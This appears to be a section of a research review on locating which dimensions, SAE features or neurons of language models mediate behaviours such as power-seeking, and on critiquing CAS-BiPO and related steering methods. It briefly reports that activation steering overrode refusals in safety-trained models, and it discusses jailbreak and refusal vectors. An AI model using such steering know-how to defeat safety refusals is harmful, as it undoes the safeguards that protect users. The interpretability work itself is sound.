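The three targets produced almost the same sparsity. At the sparsities reached, λ would be about 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0 times λ₀, so making the penalty two and a half times as heavy added only two percentage points of sparsity. The fixed penalty, at λ₀, gave 67%. Doan and colleagues sketch a proof that the sparsity converges to the target, but a shortfall of 22 points contradicts it. The formula for λ has no term that builds up while the shortfall persists, so λ stops changing once the sparsity does, even if the sparsity is still below the target.

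The study's headline figure of 10% to 30% of dimensions is therefore the target range. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking reached sparsities of 66% to 71%, so steering changed 29% to 34% of the dimensions. Hallucination and jailbreaking reached only 55% to 57%, so steering changed 43% to 45%, or roughly 1,800 of 4,096. Even BiPO's vector, the baseline, counts as 35% sparse, presumably because that many of its entries are very small.

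Some of the sparsity may come from writing the edit as a product. *Hadamard Langevin dynamics for sampling the l1-prior*, a statistics paper, notes that gradient descent on such products tends towards sparse solutions even without a penalty. This happens because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so both grow quickly when they are large and hardly move when they are small. Such results usually assume a start very close to zero, which the random mask doesn't provide, so this is only a possible explanation. Another possibility is that the code used in the experiments differs from the printed formula.

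The last two columns are also puzzling. Every masked edit is a vector that BiPO could have learned, so with full training BiPO should reach a loss at least as low. If these are training figures, BiPO's vector was not fully optimised, and the comparison between sparse and dense steering partly reflects a difference in optimisation procedures. The adaptive versions also have higher preference scores than BiPO, but the judge rates their generated text slightly lower.

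### What a working penalty would favour

Suppose we repair the penalty by removing s, so that it becomes λ‖m‖₁, and set α to 1. The data determine only the product mᵢvᵢ, since doubling mᵢ and halving vᵢ gives the same edit. The penalty and the fixed length of v determine how each product splits into mᵢ and vᵢ.

A similar problem occurs in regression. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (Hoff, 2016) writes each coefficient β as a product uw and penalises the squares of both factors. For a given β, the smallest possible value of (u² + w²)/2 is |β|, so penalising the squares of the factors is equivalent to applying the lasso's penalty to their product.

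The same reasoning applies to CAS-BiPO. For a given edit δ, we look for the mask with the smallest sum. Since vᵢ = δᵢ/mᵢ and v has length 1, the mask must satisfy

Σ δᵢ²/mᵢ² = 1

Minimising Σmᵢ under this condition makes each mᵢ proportional to |δᵢ|^(2/3). The smallest possible sum is then

(Σ |δᵢ|^(2/3))^(3/2)

If we ignore the upper limit of 1 on mask entries, penalising the mask amounts to penalising the edit. This penalty favours concentrating the edit in a few dimensions more strongly than the lasso does.

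In the earlier example with gradient (2, 2, 1, 0), the edits (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both still have a penalty of 1, but the mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) now has a penalty of 1.41. The stronger penalty therefore rules out the mixtures, but training can still end at either dimension 1 or dimension 2, depending on the random starting values.

The penalty also depends only on the sizes of the entries, not on whether the model itself uses a dimension. If the margin's gradient is 2 along a true mediator and 3 along another dimension whose activation never varies in the unsteered model, raising the margin by 6 takes a change of 3 in the first but only 2 in the second. Training would favour the second, although it plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

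If each mask entry is proportional to |δᵢ|^(2/3), the largest mask entries belong to the largest entries of the edit, so thresholding the mask selects the same dimensions as keeping the largest entries of the trained vector. A mask trained with the repaired penalty would therefore hold no information about which dimensions matter beyond the sizes of those entries.

### Why the front-door theorem does not help

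Doan and colleagues support their method with a theorem based on Judea Pearl's front-door criterion. The criterion lets researchers compute the effect of an intervention they can't carry out, even when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. For example, an unmeasured trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the trait affects tar only through smoking, researchers can still work out smoking's effect on cancer by estimating how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer, then combining the two.

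*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives the formula, for a cause A, a mediator M and an outcome Y:

P(Y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ P(Y | a′, m) P(a′)

Among other conditions, M must intercept every causal path from A to Y. Doan and colleagues take the prompt X as the cause and the residual stream H at one layer as the mediator. Their version of the formula is

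P(Y | do(H = h + δ)) = Σₕ′ P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x) P(H = h′ | X = x)

The first factor doesn't contain h′, so we can take it outside the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. This leaves P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x), the model's output probabilities when the layer holds h + δ. Anyone with the model's weights can measure these probabilities by steering the model, without inferring them from observational data.

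One of the theorem's own conditions also fails. Every relevant hidden state must have positive probability given the prompt, but a deterministic network produces exactly one hidden state per prompt, so the steered state h + δ has probability zero.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the whole layer, which carries all the information from the prompt to the output, so it doesn't help identify which dimensions mediate the behaviour. Doan and colleagues extend it to subsets that contain all the mediating dimensions, but this assumes that the search has already succeeded. The condition about causal paths fails for most subsets because the remaining dimensions also carry information from the prompt to the output.

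### What the 94.3% measures

The main evidence that the masks find mediators comes from a power-seeking experiment on Llama-2-7B. The mask had a target sparsity of 80% and kept 1,092 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 26.7%. Doan and colleagues steered at layer 15 and measured how much each dimension changed at layer 16. They report that the masked dimensions captured 94.3% of the change, while a random subset of the same size captured 51.2%. Of the 50 dimensions that changed most, 49 were in the mask.

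The architecture alone would produce much of this pattern. Layer 16 adds its update u(h), so without steering the residual stream becomes h + u(h). With steering it becomes h + δ + u(h + δ). The difference between the two is

δ + [u(h + δ) − u(h)]

The edit δ passes straight through to the next layer, and it is non-zero only in the masked dimensions. Suppose there are four dimensions, δ is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the layer's update changes by 0.1 in each dimension. The total change is (1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so 79% of it is in the masked dimension. The share would be the same whichever dimension we had masked. The published plots fit this account, since the largest entries of the steering vector and the largest changes at layer 16 are both around 0.3.

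The random subset doesn't control for this, because Doan and colleagues steered through the learned mask and then looked at randomly chosen dimensions, most of which had not been edited. The very small p-values they report therefore mainly show that edited dimensions change more than unedited ones.

The percentage itself is also doubtful. The average absolute change was 0.0381 in the masked dimensions and 0.0174 over all dimensions. The mask's share of the total is therefore

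(1,092 × 0.0381) / (4,096 × 0.0174) = 41.6/71.3 ≈ 58%

For the random subset, which averaged 0.0177, the same calculation gives 27%, as expected from its size. The reported 51.2% is close to 51.7%, the square root of 26.7%. This suggests that each published percentage is the Euclidean length of the change within the subset divided by the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Such ratios don't add up to 100%, so they aren't shares. For example, if the change is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the two dimensions "capture" 60% and 80%. Doan and colleagues divide the captured percentage by the subset's size to get an efficiency of 3.54 for the mask and 1.92 for the random subset. But a random subset can't, on average, be nearly twice as efficient as the full set it comes from.

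If the mask accounts for 58% of the absolute change, the other 42% is in dimensions that the edit did not change directly. The mask controls which dimensions are edited, but a single layer can spread much of the edit's effect to others. Sparse steering may still cause fewer side effects, but the number of unedited dimensions is a poor measure of them.

### The missing comparisons

To show that the choice of dimensions matters, researchers need to steer through other masks of the same size and compare the answers. A random mask would test whether any 27% of the dimensions would work. A mask that keeps the largest entries of BiPO's vector would test whether learning the mask improves on simple pruning. They should rescale each edit to the same length, since removing entries also weakens it.

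Doan and colleagues did neither. Simple pruning could be a strong competitor, judging by results on refusal vectors. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that dropping the smallest entries of these vectors preserved most of the effect up to about 80% sparsity on one model, which is sparser than any mask CAS-BiPO is reported to have reached.

The existing training runs could also provide some evidence. Each setting has three seeds, so one could check how much the three masks overlap. Little overlap would show that the mask depends on chance. One could also compare masks for different behaviours at the same layer, such as power-seeking and hallucination in Llama-2-7B. Dimensions that appear in both masks may affect answers in general, for example by making the model more agreeable.

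Ernst and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their own method, DSI, by grouping 150 text concepts according to how many neurons their sets shared. This gave 26 groups covering 135 of the concepts, and the concepts within most groups were related in meaning. DSI had no information about meaning when it chose the neurons, so this is some evidence that its choices aren't arbitrary. DSI's strict limit on the number of neurons also avoids the problem of missed targets.

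### Matching output distributions instead of preferences

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (ICLR 2026) questions whether preferences are the right training signal. It hypothesizes that effective steering requires finding the model's own mechanisms, and it attributes overfitting and unnatural text in existing methods to strong training objectives borrowed from fine-tuning. Its method is called Concept DAS (CDAS).

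DAS, distributed alignment search, is a way of finding where a model represents a variable. It looks for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, along which one can exchange values between two runs. For a single direction w of length 1, the exchange replaces the hidden vector h with

h + (w·h′ − w·h)w

where h′ is the hidden vector from the other run. Take h = (1, 2), h′ = (3, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h is 2.2 and w·h′ is 1.8, so the new vector is (0.76, 1.68). Its value along w is now 1.8, as in the other run, and nothing has changed at right angles to w. This is activation patching applied to a direction instead of a component.

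CDAS learns such an intervention by matching the model's output distribution after the exchange to the distribution it would have if the concept were different. Suppose the model accepts an offer of power with probability 0.6 when the concept is present. The target is then 0.6, and a probability of 0.9 would count as an error, whereas BiPO's loss would keep falling as acceptance became more likely relative to refusal. The exchanged values come from actual runs, so they also set the strength of the intervention in both directions, which reduces the need to tune α by hand.

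The comparison with preference-trained methods uses AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering towards several hundred concepts. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. CDAS doesn't always do better than preference optimisation, though it may benefit more from larger models. In two case studies, it overrode refusals in safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor in a model's chain of thought, while preserving general performance.

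On AxBench, Wu and colleagues report scores of 0.17 to 0.22 for BiPO's vectors on two sizes of Gemma 2, 0.61 to 0.89 for vectors trained with their own method, RePS, and 0.70 to 1.08 for well-written prompts. They suspect that BiPO does poorly because its loss keeps the steered model close to the original, which would be a handicap when the original is very unlikely to produce the desired text. AxBench concepts are often topics, such as terms related to apple trees, so these scores may be weak evidence of how well the methods steer power-seeking. Still, they suggest that matching BiPO, as CAS-BiPO nearly does, is a modest standard for a steering method.

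CDAS can't directly replace CAS-BiPO either. Like activation patching, it needs a second prompt, which an ordinary preference pair lacks, and like sparse shift autoencoders, it finds directions that may involve every dimension of the residual stream. A successful exchange is better evidence about the model's own mechanism than a successful push, but it locates that mechanism in a subspace, so there may be no short list of individual dimensions that transmit the behaviour.

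## Searching among sparse autoencoder features

A behaviour that takes many raw dimensions to describe may take only a few units of another kind, such as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train an SAE on a model's hidden vectors, without labels or preferences, and then use preference pairs to decide which of its many features matter.

### One feature, many dimensions

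An SAE's encoder turns a hidden vector h into a list of activations f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and b is a constant vector. Training works much as it does for sparse shift autoencoders, but on the hidden vectors themselves instead of the differences between them.

Take a model with four dimensions and an SAE with these four directions:

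- d₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- d₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)
- d₃ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- d₄ = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

Raising feature 1 by 2 adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the hidden vector, so an edit to one feature changes every dimension. The edit (1, 0, 0, 0) changes only one dimension, but it involves every feature because it equals half of d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄. Both edits are sparse in one description and dense in the other, as with rotated axes.

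Searching over features instead of dimensions can also change which candidate looks best. Raising feature i by 1 changes the preference margin by g·dᵢ, to first order. With the earlier gradient g = (2, 2, 1, 0), the four features score 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Dimensions 1 and 2 were tied, but feature 1 now scores highest, and raising it by 0.8 raises the margin by 2. Our choice of directions broke the tie without any new preference data, so the result is only as good as those directions.

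Real SAEs also have more features (often 16,384 or more) than the model has dimensions. With 642 preference pairs, that leaves even more unknowns per equation than before. But only about a hundred features are active on any one token, so a method that edits only active features has far fewer candidates at each step.

### Features that predict preferences

The simplest way to use preference pairs is to look for features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *SparseRM* to build a small reward model. They run the language model on a prompt and response, encode the last token's hidden vector with a sparse autoencoder, and record which features are active. A feature's score is the share of preferred responses on which it is active minus the share of rejected ones. They keep the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.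 The reward model takes as input the inner products of the hidden vector with the directions of these 256 features.

The table shows how often reward models with different inputs chose the right response, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The three datasets test general safety, resistance to adversarial prompts, and truthfulness.

| Input to the reward model | Safety | Adversarial | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
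| Inner products with the 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Inner products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole hidden vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Selecting directions improves accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points over choosing them at random. The information about which response is better is evidently spread so widely through the hidden vector that almost any few hundred directions can recover most of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores this information, and even weaker evidence of which features it uses to write a good response.

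As with AUSteer, the activations are taken after the response is complete, so a feature may predict the preference without helping to produce the response. Testing whether it helps requires changing the feature and seeing what the model writes.

Liu and colleagues don't attempt this, since their aim is to filter training data. The selected directions did slightly better at that than the whole hidden vector. Models trained on pairs filtered with the directions scored 79.9% on safety, against 78.7% with the whole vector, and had smaller leads on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the directions generalising better from the original pairs to text the model generates. That would make the features a robust summary of what people prefer without making them mediators of the model's behaviour.

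### Editing features that are already active

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, also compare how often features are active in preferred and rejected responses, but they go on to edit the features while the model writes. They use two SAEs, one at an early layer to describe the prompt and one at a late layer to control the response. The method works as follows:

1. For each preference pair, note which prompt features are unusually frequent. For every output feature, subtract the share of tokens on which it is active in the rejected response from the share in the preferred one.
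2. For each combination of a prompt feature and an output feature, average these differences over all pairs, counting a pair as zero if its prompt lacks the prompt feature.
3. Given a new prompt, take its 32 most frequent prompt features and add up their averages for each output feature. Select the 16 output features with the lowest totals.
4. At each token of the response, reduce whichever of the 16 are active. The reduction is α times the largest activation on that token, and no activation goes below zero.

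Suppose 40 of 100 prompts ask for advice. On those prompts, a feature for filler phrases is active on 4% of the tokens in preferred responses and 10% in rejected ones. The average in step 2 is 0.4 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.024, so the method will tend to suppress filler when someone asks for advice. In step 4, with α = 0.2 and a largest activation of 10, the reduction is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so activations of 5, 1.5 and 0 become 3, 0 and 0.

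The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts on many subjects. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers in a conversation out of 10, the method raised Gemma-2-2B from 3.91 to 4.39, Gemma-2-9B from 4.39 to 5.02 and Qwen3-8B from 4.12 to 4.86. Fine-tuning on the same data raised their scores to 4.36, 5.05 and 5.52, respectively. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, the method improved the scores of two models but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 21.1 to 20.0. With only 250 pairs, the two larger models kept most of their improvement on MT-Bench, but Gemma-2-2B reached only 3.95.

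Editing one fixed set of features for every prompt lowered all three models' scores on MT-Bench. This casts doubt on the definition of the mediating set, which assumes that one set works for all prompts. A broad preference for good answers probably needs different edits in different contexts. A narrow behaviour such as power-seeking may need less variation, but this needs to be tested.

### What the selected features represent

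To see what preferences look like in terms of features, Wedgwood and colleagues ranked the late-layer features of Gemma-2-9B by their totals over all prompt features. They had a language model describe and classify the 50 features with the lowest totals (to suppress), the 50 with the highest (to promote) and 50 random features for comparison.

| Category | To suppress | To promote | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
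| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content (topics and things) | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure (position and layout) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The top features in the first list concern filler phrases, questions about illegal or harmful activities, polite openings, first-person opinions and short connectives. Only the one about harmful activities relates directly to safety. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that discourse and style dominate the directions they found. No human checked the labels systematically, but the difference from the random sample is too large for a few mislabelled features to explain.

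Some of it may come from the method, though. Summing over all prompts favours features that are useful everywhere, and ways of opening an answer occur in more conversations than any single topic does. The late layer also matters, because features there tend to correspond to particular words the model is about to write.

Features that don't affect preferences can also score highly if they covary with features that do. Under the assumptions of Wedgwood and colleagues' theorem, the scores are the features' true preference weights multiplied by their covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If only feature 1 matters, so that the weights are (1, 0), the scores are (1, 0.8), and feature 2 may well be selected too. The improvement on MT-Bench shows that editing the selected features together helps, but none of the baselines edits randomly chosen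 active features, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

### Training a network to choose the features

Instead of computing scores, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, train a small network, called an adapter, to decide how much to change each feature. The method is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). The language model and the SAE stay fixed. At each token, the adapter takes the hidden vector h and computes one number per feature, uᵢ. The change to feature i is

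vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

where τᵢ is a threshold that the adapter also learns. With a threshold of 0.5, the numbers 0.3, −0.9 and 1.2 become 0, −0.4 and 0.7, so the adapter leaves the first feature alone, suppresses the second and amplifies the third. The model continues with h plus the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its feature's direction.

Training again uses UltraFeedback. The loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and adds a penalty on the sum of |vᵢ|. On average, the trained adapter changed 95 features per token in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B. It reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the smaller model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the larger one, about as much as fine-tuning the whole model did.

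To find which features were responsible, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort them by their descriptions into style (punctuation, lists, Markdown), alignment (honesty, safety, ethics) and neither. They then set the adapter's changes to zero for one category at a time and measured the loss again.

| Changes removed | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
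| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Removing the style changes undoes more than half of the improvement in the smaller model, while removing the alignment changes makes almost no difference. The larger model shows a weaker contrast in the same direction, although its style category is smaller than its alignment category. This is better evidence than SparseRM's because it comes from an intervention, but it concerns the adapter's effect, not the unsteered model. The sorting into categories was also imperfect, and its correlation with hand-assigned labels was between 0.45 and 0.76.

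For Gemma-2-9B, removing style features alone raises the loss by 0.75 and removing alignment features alone raises it by 0.21, but removing both (last row) raises it by 1.64, well over the sum. This would be expected if each group can partly substitute for the other. A second experiment supports this reading. Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that could not change style features, and on Gemma-2-9B it reached a loss of 2.62, nearly as low as the original 2.46. So the original adapter relied heavily on style features, but one that could not change them fitted the preferences almost as well. The smaller model did depend on style features, since its loss rose to 3.90 under the same restriction.

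Gemma-2-9B's answers became much worse even though the preference loss was low. With the original adapter, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Without style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6%. FSRL therefore identifies the features that best reduce the preference loss, and these do not necessarily improve the text.

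FSRL and DSPA both started from UltraFeedback and Gemma 2, and both found that features for presentation matter more than features for substance. FSRL relied on formatting, while DSPA relied on conversational manner and used few structural features. The studies used different layers, SAEs and categories, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. The shared finding fits what Movva and colleagues saw in human votes, and it is a reason for caution with broad preference data. It does not show that style would dominate in pairs about power-seeking, where the two responses differ in substance by design.

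### Features that respond and features that control

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that such a feature may do little to make the model produce that kind of text. They find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would most promote if it went straight to the model's output. Their input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For their output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the listed tokens become.

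One feature in layer 8 of the model responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it makes the model write fluently about hair. In random samples of 100 features per layer, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores were typical of late ones, and few features scored high on both.

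Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. This test is a little circular, because the same tokens define both the score and the success. AxBench is more independent, because a judge model rates the text. With a stricter cut-off of 0.1, the average AxBench score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower SAE scores reported in the AxBench paper. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gains are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The filtered averages also seem to leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, which makes the remaining ones easier. The best of these averages is still only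 about half the score of a well-written prompt.

The principle is still sound, and other work has adopted it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) takes the 300 features most over-represented on task prompts, clamps each one, and drops those that barely change the output probabilities. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering. It finds that features pointing in a similar direction to a trained probe often steer about equally well, which it links to SAEs' tendency to split one concept over several features.

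There is no list of 20 tokens for power-seeking, so Arad and colleagues' score doesn't transfer directly. One can instead use preference pairs, amplifying each candidate feature and measuring the change in the preference margin. A first estimate of that change, g·dᵢ, takes little compute. A feature that changes the output without favouring the preferred response would score near zero, whereas a filter that accepts any change in the output would keep it.

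### Different autoencoders, different features

All of this depends on which features the SAE learned, and a second SAE may learn different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the hidden space, rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

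Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, under a lenient standard that allows two matching directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart. Most features fell into either a large group that reappeared in nearly every run or a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Deleting the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features' descriptions mostly concerned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The two studies' percentages are not comparable because they used different models, SAE sizes and matching rules.

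Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. In the four-dimensional example, one run might find d₁ and d₂ while another finds (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which span the same plane. A search using the first SAE would identify feature 1 as the mediator, and a search using the second would identify something else. It would make sense to repeat the search with several SAEs, name individual features only if they recur, and otherwise report the subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the stable features of many runs, with little loss of accuracy, and a search could start from one of those. The choice of SAE also affected DSPA's results for Gemma-2-9B, where replacing the public SAEs with versions fine-tuned on conversations raised the score from 3.04 to 3.48 under a stricter judge.

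SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's hidden vectors. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs may have improved since then. FSRL and DSPA avoid this damage by adding only the change in the features to the original hidden vector, so whatever the SAE missed stays in place, but they can't edit it. If part of a behaviour depends on what the SAE missed, the search will miss that part too or select the nearest features that the SAE does have.

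### Neurons or learned features

A neuron here means one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron. The standard argument against studying models neuron by neuron, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. On this view, a network has more concepts than neurons and has to represent several with each neuron, so researchers must first separate the concepts with a tool such as an SAE.

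Nick Cammarata, who helped to establish that view, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples, and that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron grows from one concept into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

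In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) set the weakest 92% of activations in the specialised perceptrons ("experts") of a Qwen model to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

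Research published by Anthropic also weakens the argument that neurons hopelessly mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire, the same distinction that Arad and colleagues drew for SAE features. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" when it fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of a Gospel. Judged only by the text it fires on, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

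According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. On each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the list of neurons behind a behaviour may be too long to be useful. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

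Neurons have two practical advantages over SAE features in a search with preference data. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on the random seed used to train a second network, and their contributions add up exactly to the perceptron's output. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. This makes it like an SAE feature whose direction comes from the model's own weights, and one can score it the same way, by multiplying that vector by g at the point where the neuron writes. They found that such vectors steer about as well as trained methods, though they chose neurons from descriptions and examples, not from preference pairs. SAE features, however, can also capture what attention heads contribute, and can combine the contributions of many neurons into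 one unit.

Neither side's findings apply directly to the dimensions that CAS-BiPO selects. A neuron's fixed vector generally has non-zero entries in most dimensions of the residual stream, as d₁ does in the example. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so by layer 15 each of the 4,096 dimensions sums contributions from well over 100,000 neurons and from attention heads. Dimension 310 could therefore have no clear function even if every one of those neurons had a single clear one.

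A fixed direction may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer well towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary vectors may be more consistent. But the jailbreaking vectors of Doan and colleagues also had very different effects at α = 1 and α = 2. The features, neurons or dimensions that mediate a behaviour at one strength may therefore not be the ones that mediate it at another.

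## Testing a proposed set of mediators without an answer key

A search for mediators produces a set of dimensions, attention heads or features. Researchers have no correct set to compare it with, but they can measure whether it behaves differently from a carelessly chosen set, as real mediators should. It makes sense to begin with the tests that take the least work, since many proposed sets will fail them.

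### Pruning baselines

A random mask takes no effort to make, and a mask that keeps the largest entries of an existing steering vector takes almost none. If a learned mask steers no better than these, its success is no evidence that it contains the right dimensions. CAS-BiPO has yet to be compared with either, but Cheng and colleagues made both comparisons for vectors that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They used vectors computed by subtraction for all three models, and for Gemma and Llama they also trained vectors, some on examples of the target response and some on preference pairs.

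To decide which entries of the steering vector to prune, they generated responses with steering and found each token where the steered and unsteered models would choose differently. At these tokens, they subtracted the logit of the unsteered choice from that of the steered choice. They then computed the gradient of this difference with respect to every dimension at the steering layer, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full. One version of the method drops the dimensions with the smallest gradients. The other multiplies each gradient by the vector's corresponding entry and drops the dimensions with the smallest products, gᵢvᵢ. Neither version needs preference labels, because the model's outputs with and without steering replace the preferred and rejected responses.

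Both versions kept most of the steering effect with about 85% of the entries removed in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. But dropping the smallest entries also worked until about 80% were removed, and dropping entries at random worked until about 40% were removed.

The preference-trained vectors are the closest to CAS-BiPO. The table shows how often they worked at sparsities near CAS-BiPO's for power-seeking, where its mask leaves out 73% of the dimensions.

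| Model and share of entries dropped | Direction of steering | Full vector | Smallest gradients dropped | Smallest entries dropped | Random entries dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 81% | Away from refusal | 80% | 73% | 81% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 81% | Towards refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 76% | Away from refusal | 81% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 76% | Towards refusal | 100% | 100% | 96% | 44% |

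In every row, dropping the smallest entries does about as well as using gradients, and even random dropping does well in two of the four rows. That a mask of this size still steers the model is therefore weak evidence about which dimensions matter. The figures for steering away from refusal come from 100 prompts and have a standard error of about 4 points.

The methods differ more at higher sparsity. In Gemma, with 95% of the subtraction vector's entries removed, steering towards refusal worked on 93.5% of prompts after gradient pruning and on 52% after dropping the smallest entries. A researcher should therefore shrink the learned mask and the baselines together until the baselines fail, then check whether the learned mask still works.

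Cheng and colleagues suggest that dropping entries at random works because many dimensions carry the refusal signal redundantly. The vector may also have been stronger than necessary. To first order, keeping a random 60% of the entries gives 60% of the full effect, as does using the full vector at α = 0.6. If the full vector works equally well at that strength, the excess strength is enough to explain the result.

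A mask that beats many random masks contains dimensions that are better than average for steering. A mask no better than random would rank first against 99 random masks only one time in a hundred. If the learned mask fails to beat a mask that keeps the vector's largest entries, learning it has added nothing over choosing dimensions by the size of their entries.

### Repeating the search

A mask should not depend much on the random seed. To judge whether two masks agree, one needs to know how much they would overlap by chance. Two random sets of 1,092 dimensions out of 4,096 share on average

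1,092 × 1,092 / 4,096 ≈ 291

dimensions, or 27% of each set, with a standard deviation of about 12.5. An overlap of 375 is almost seven standard deviations above chance, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, yet 66% of each mask would still be absent from the other. The size of the overlap is therefore more informative than its significance.

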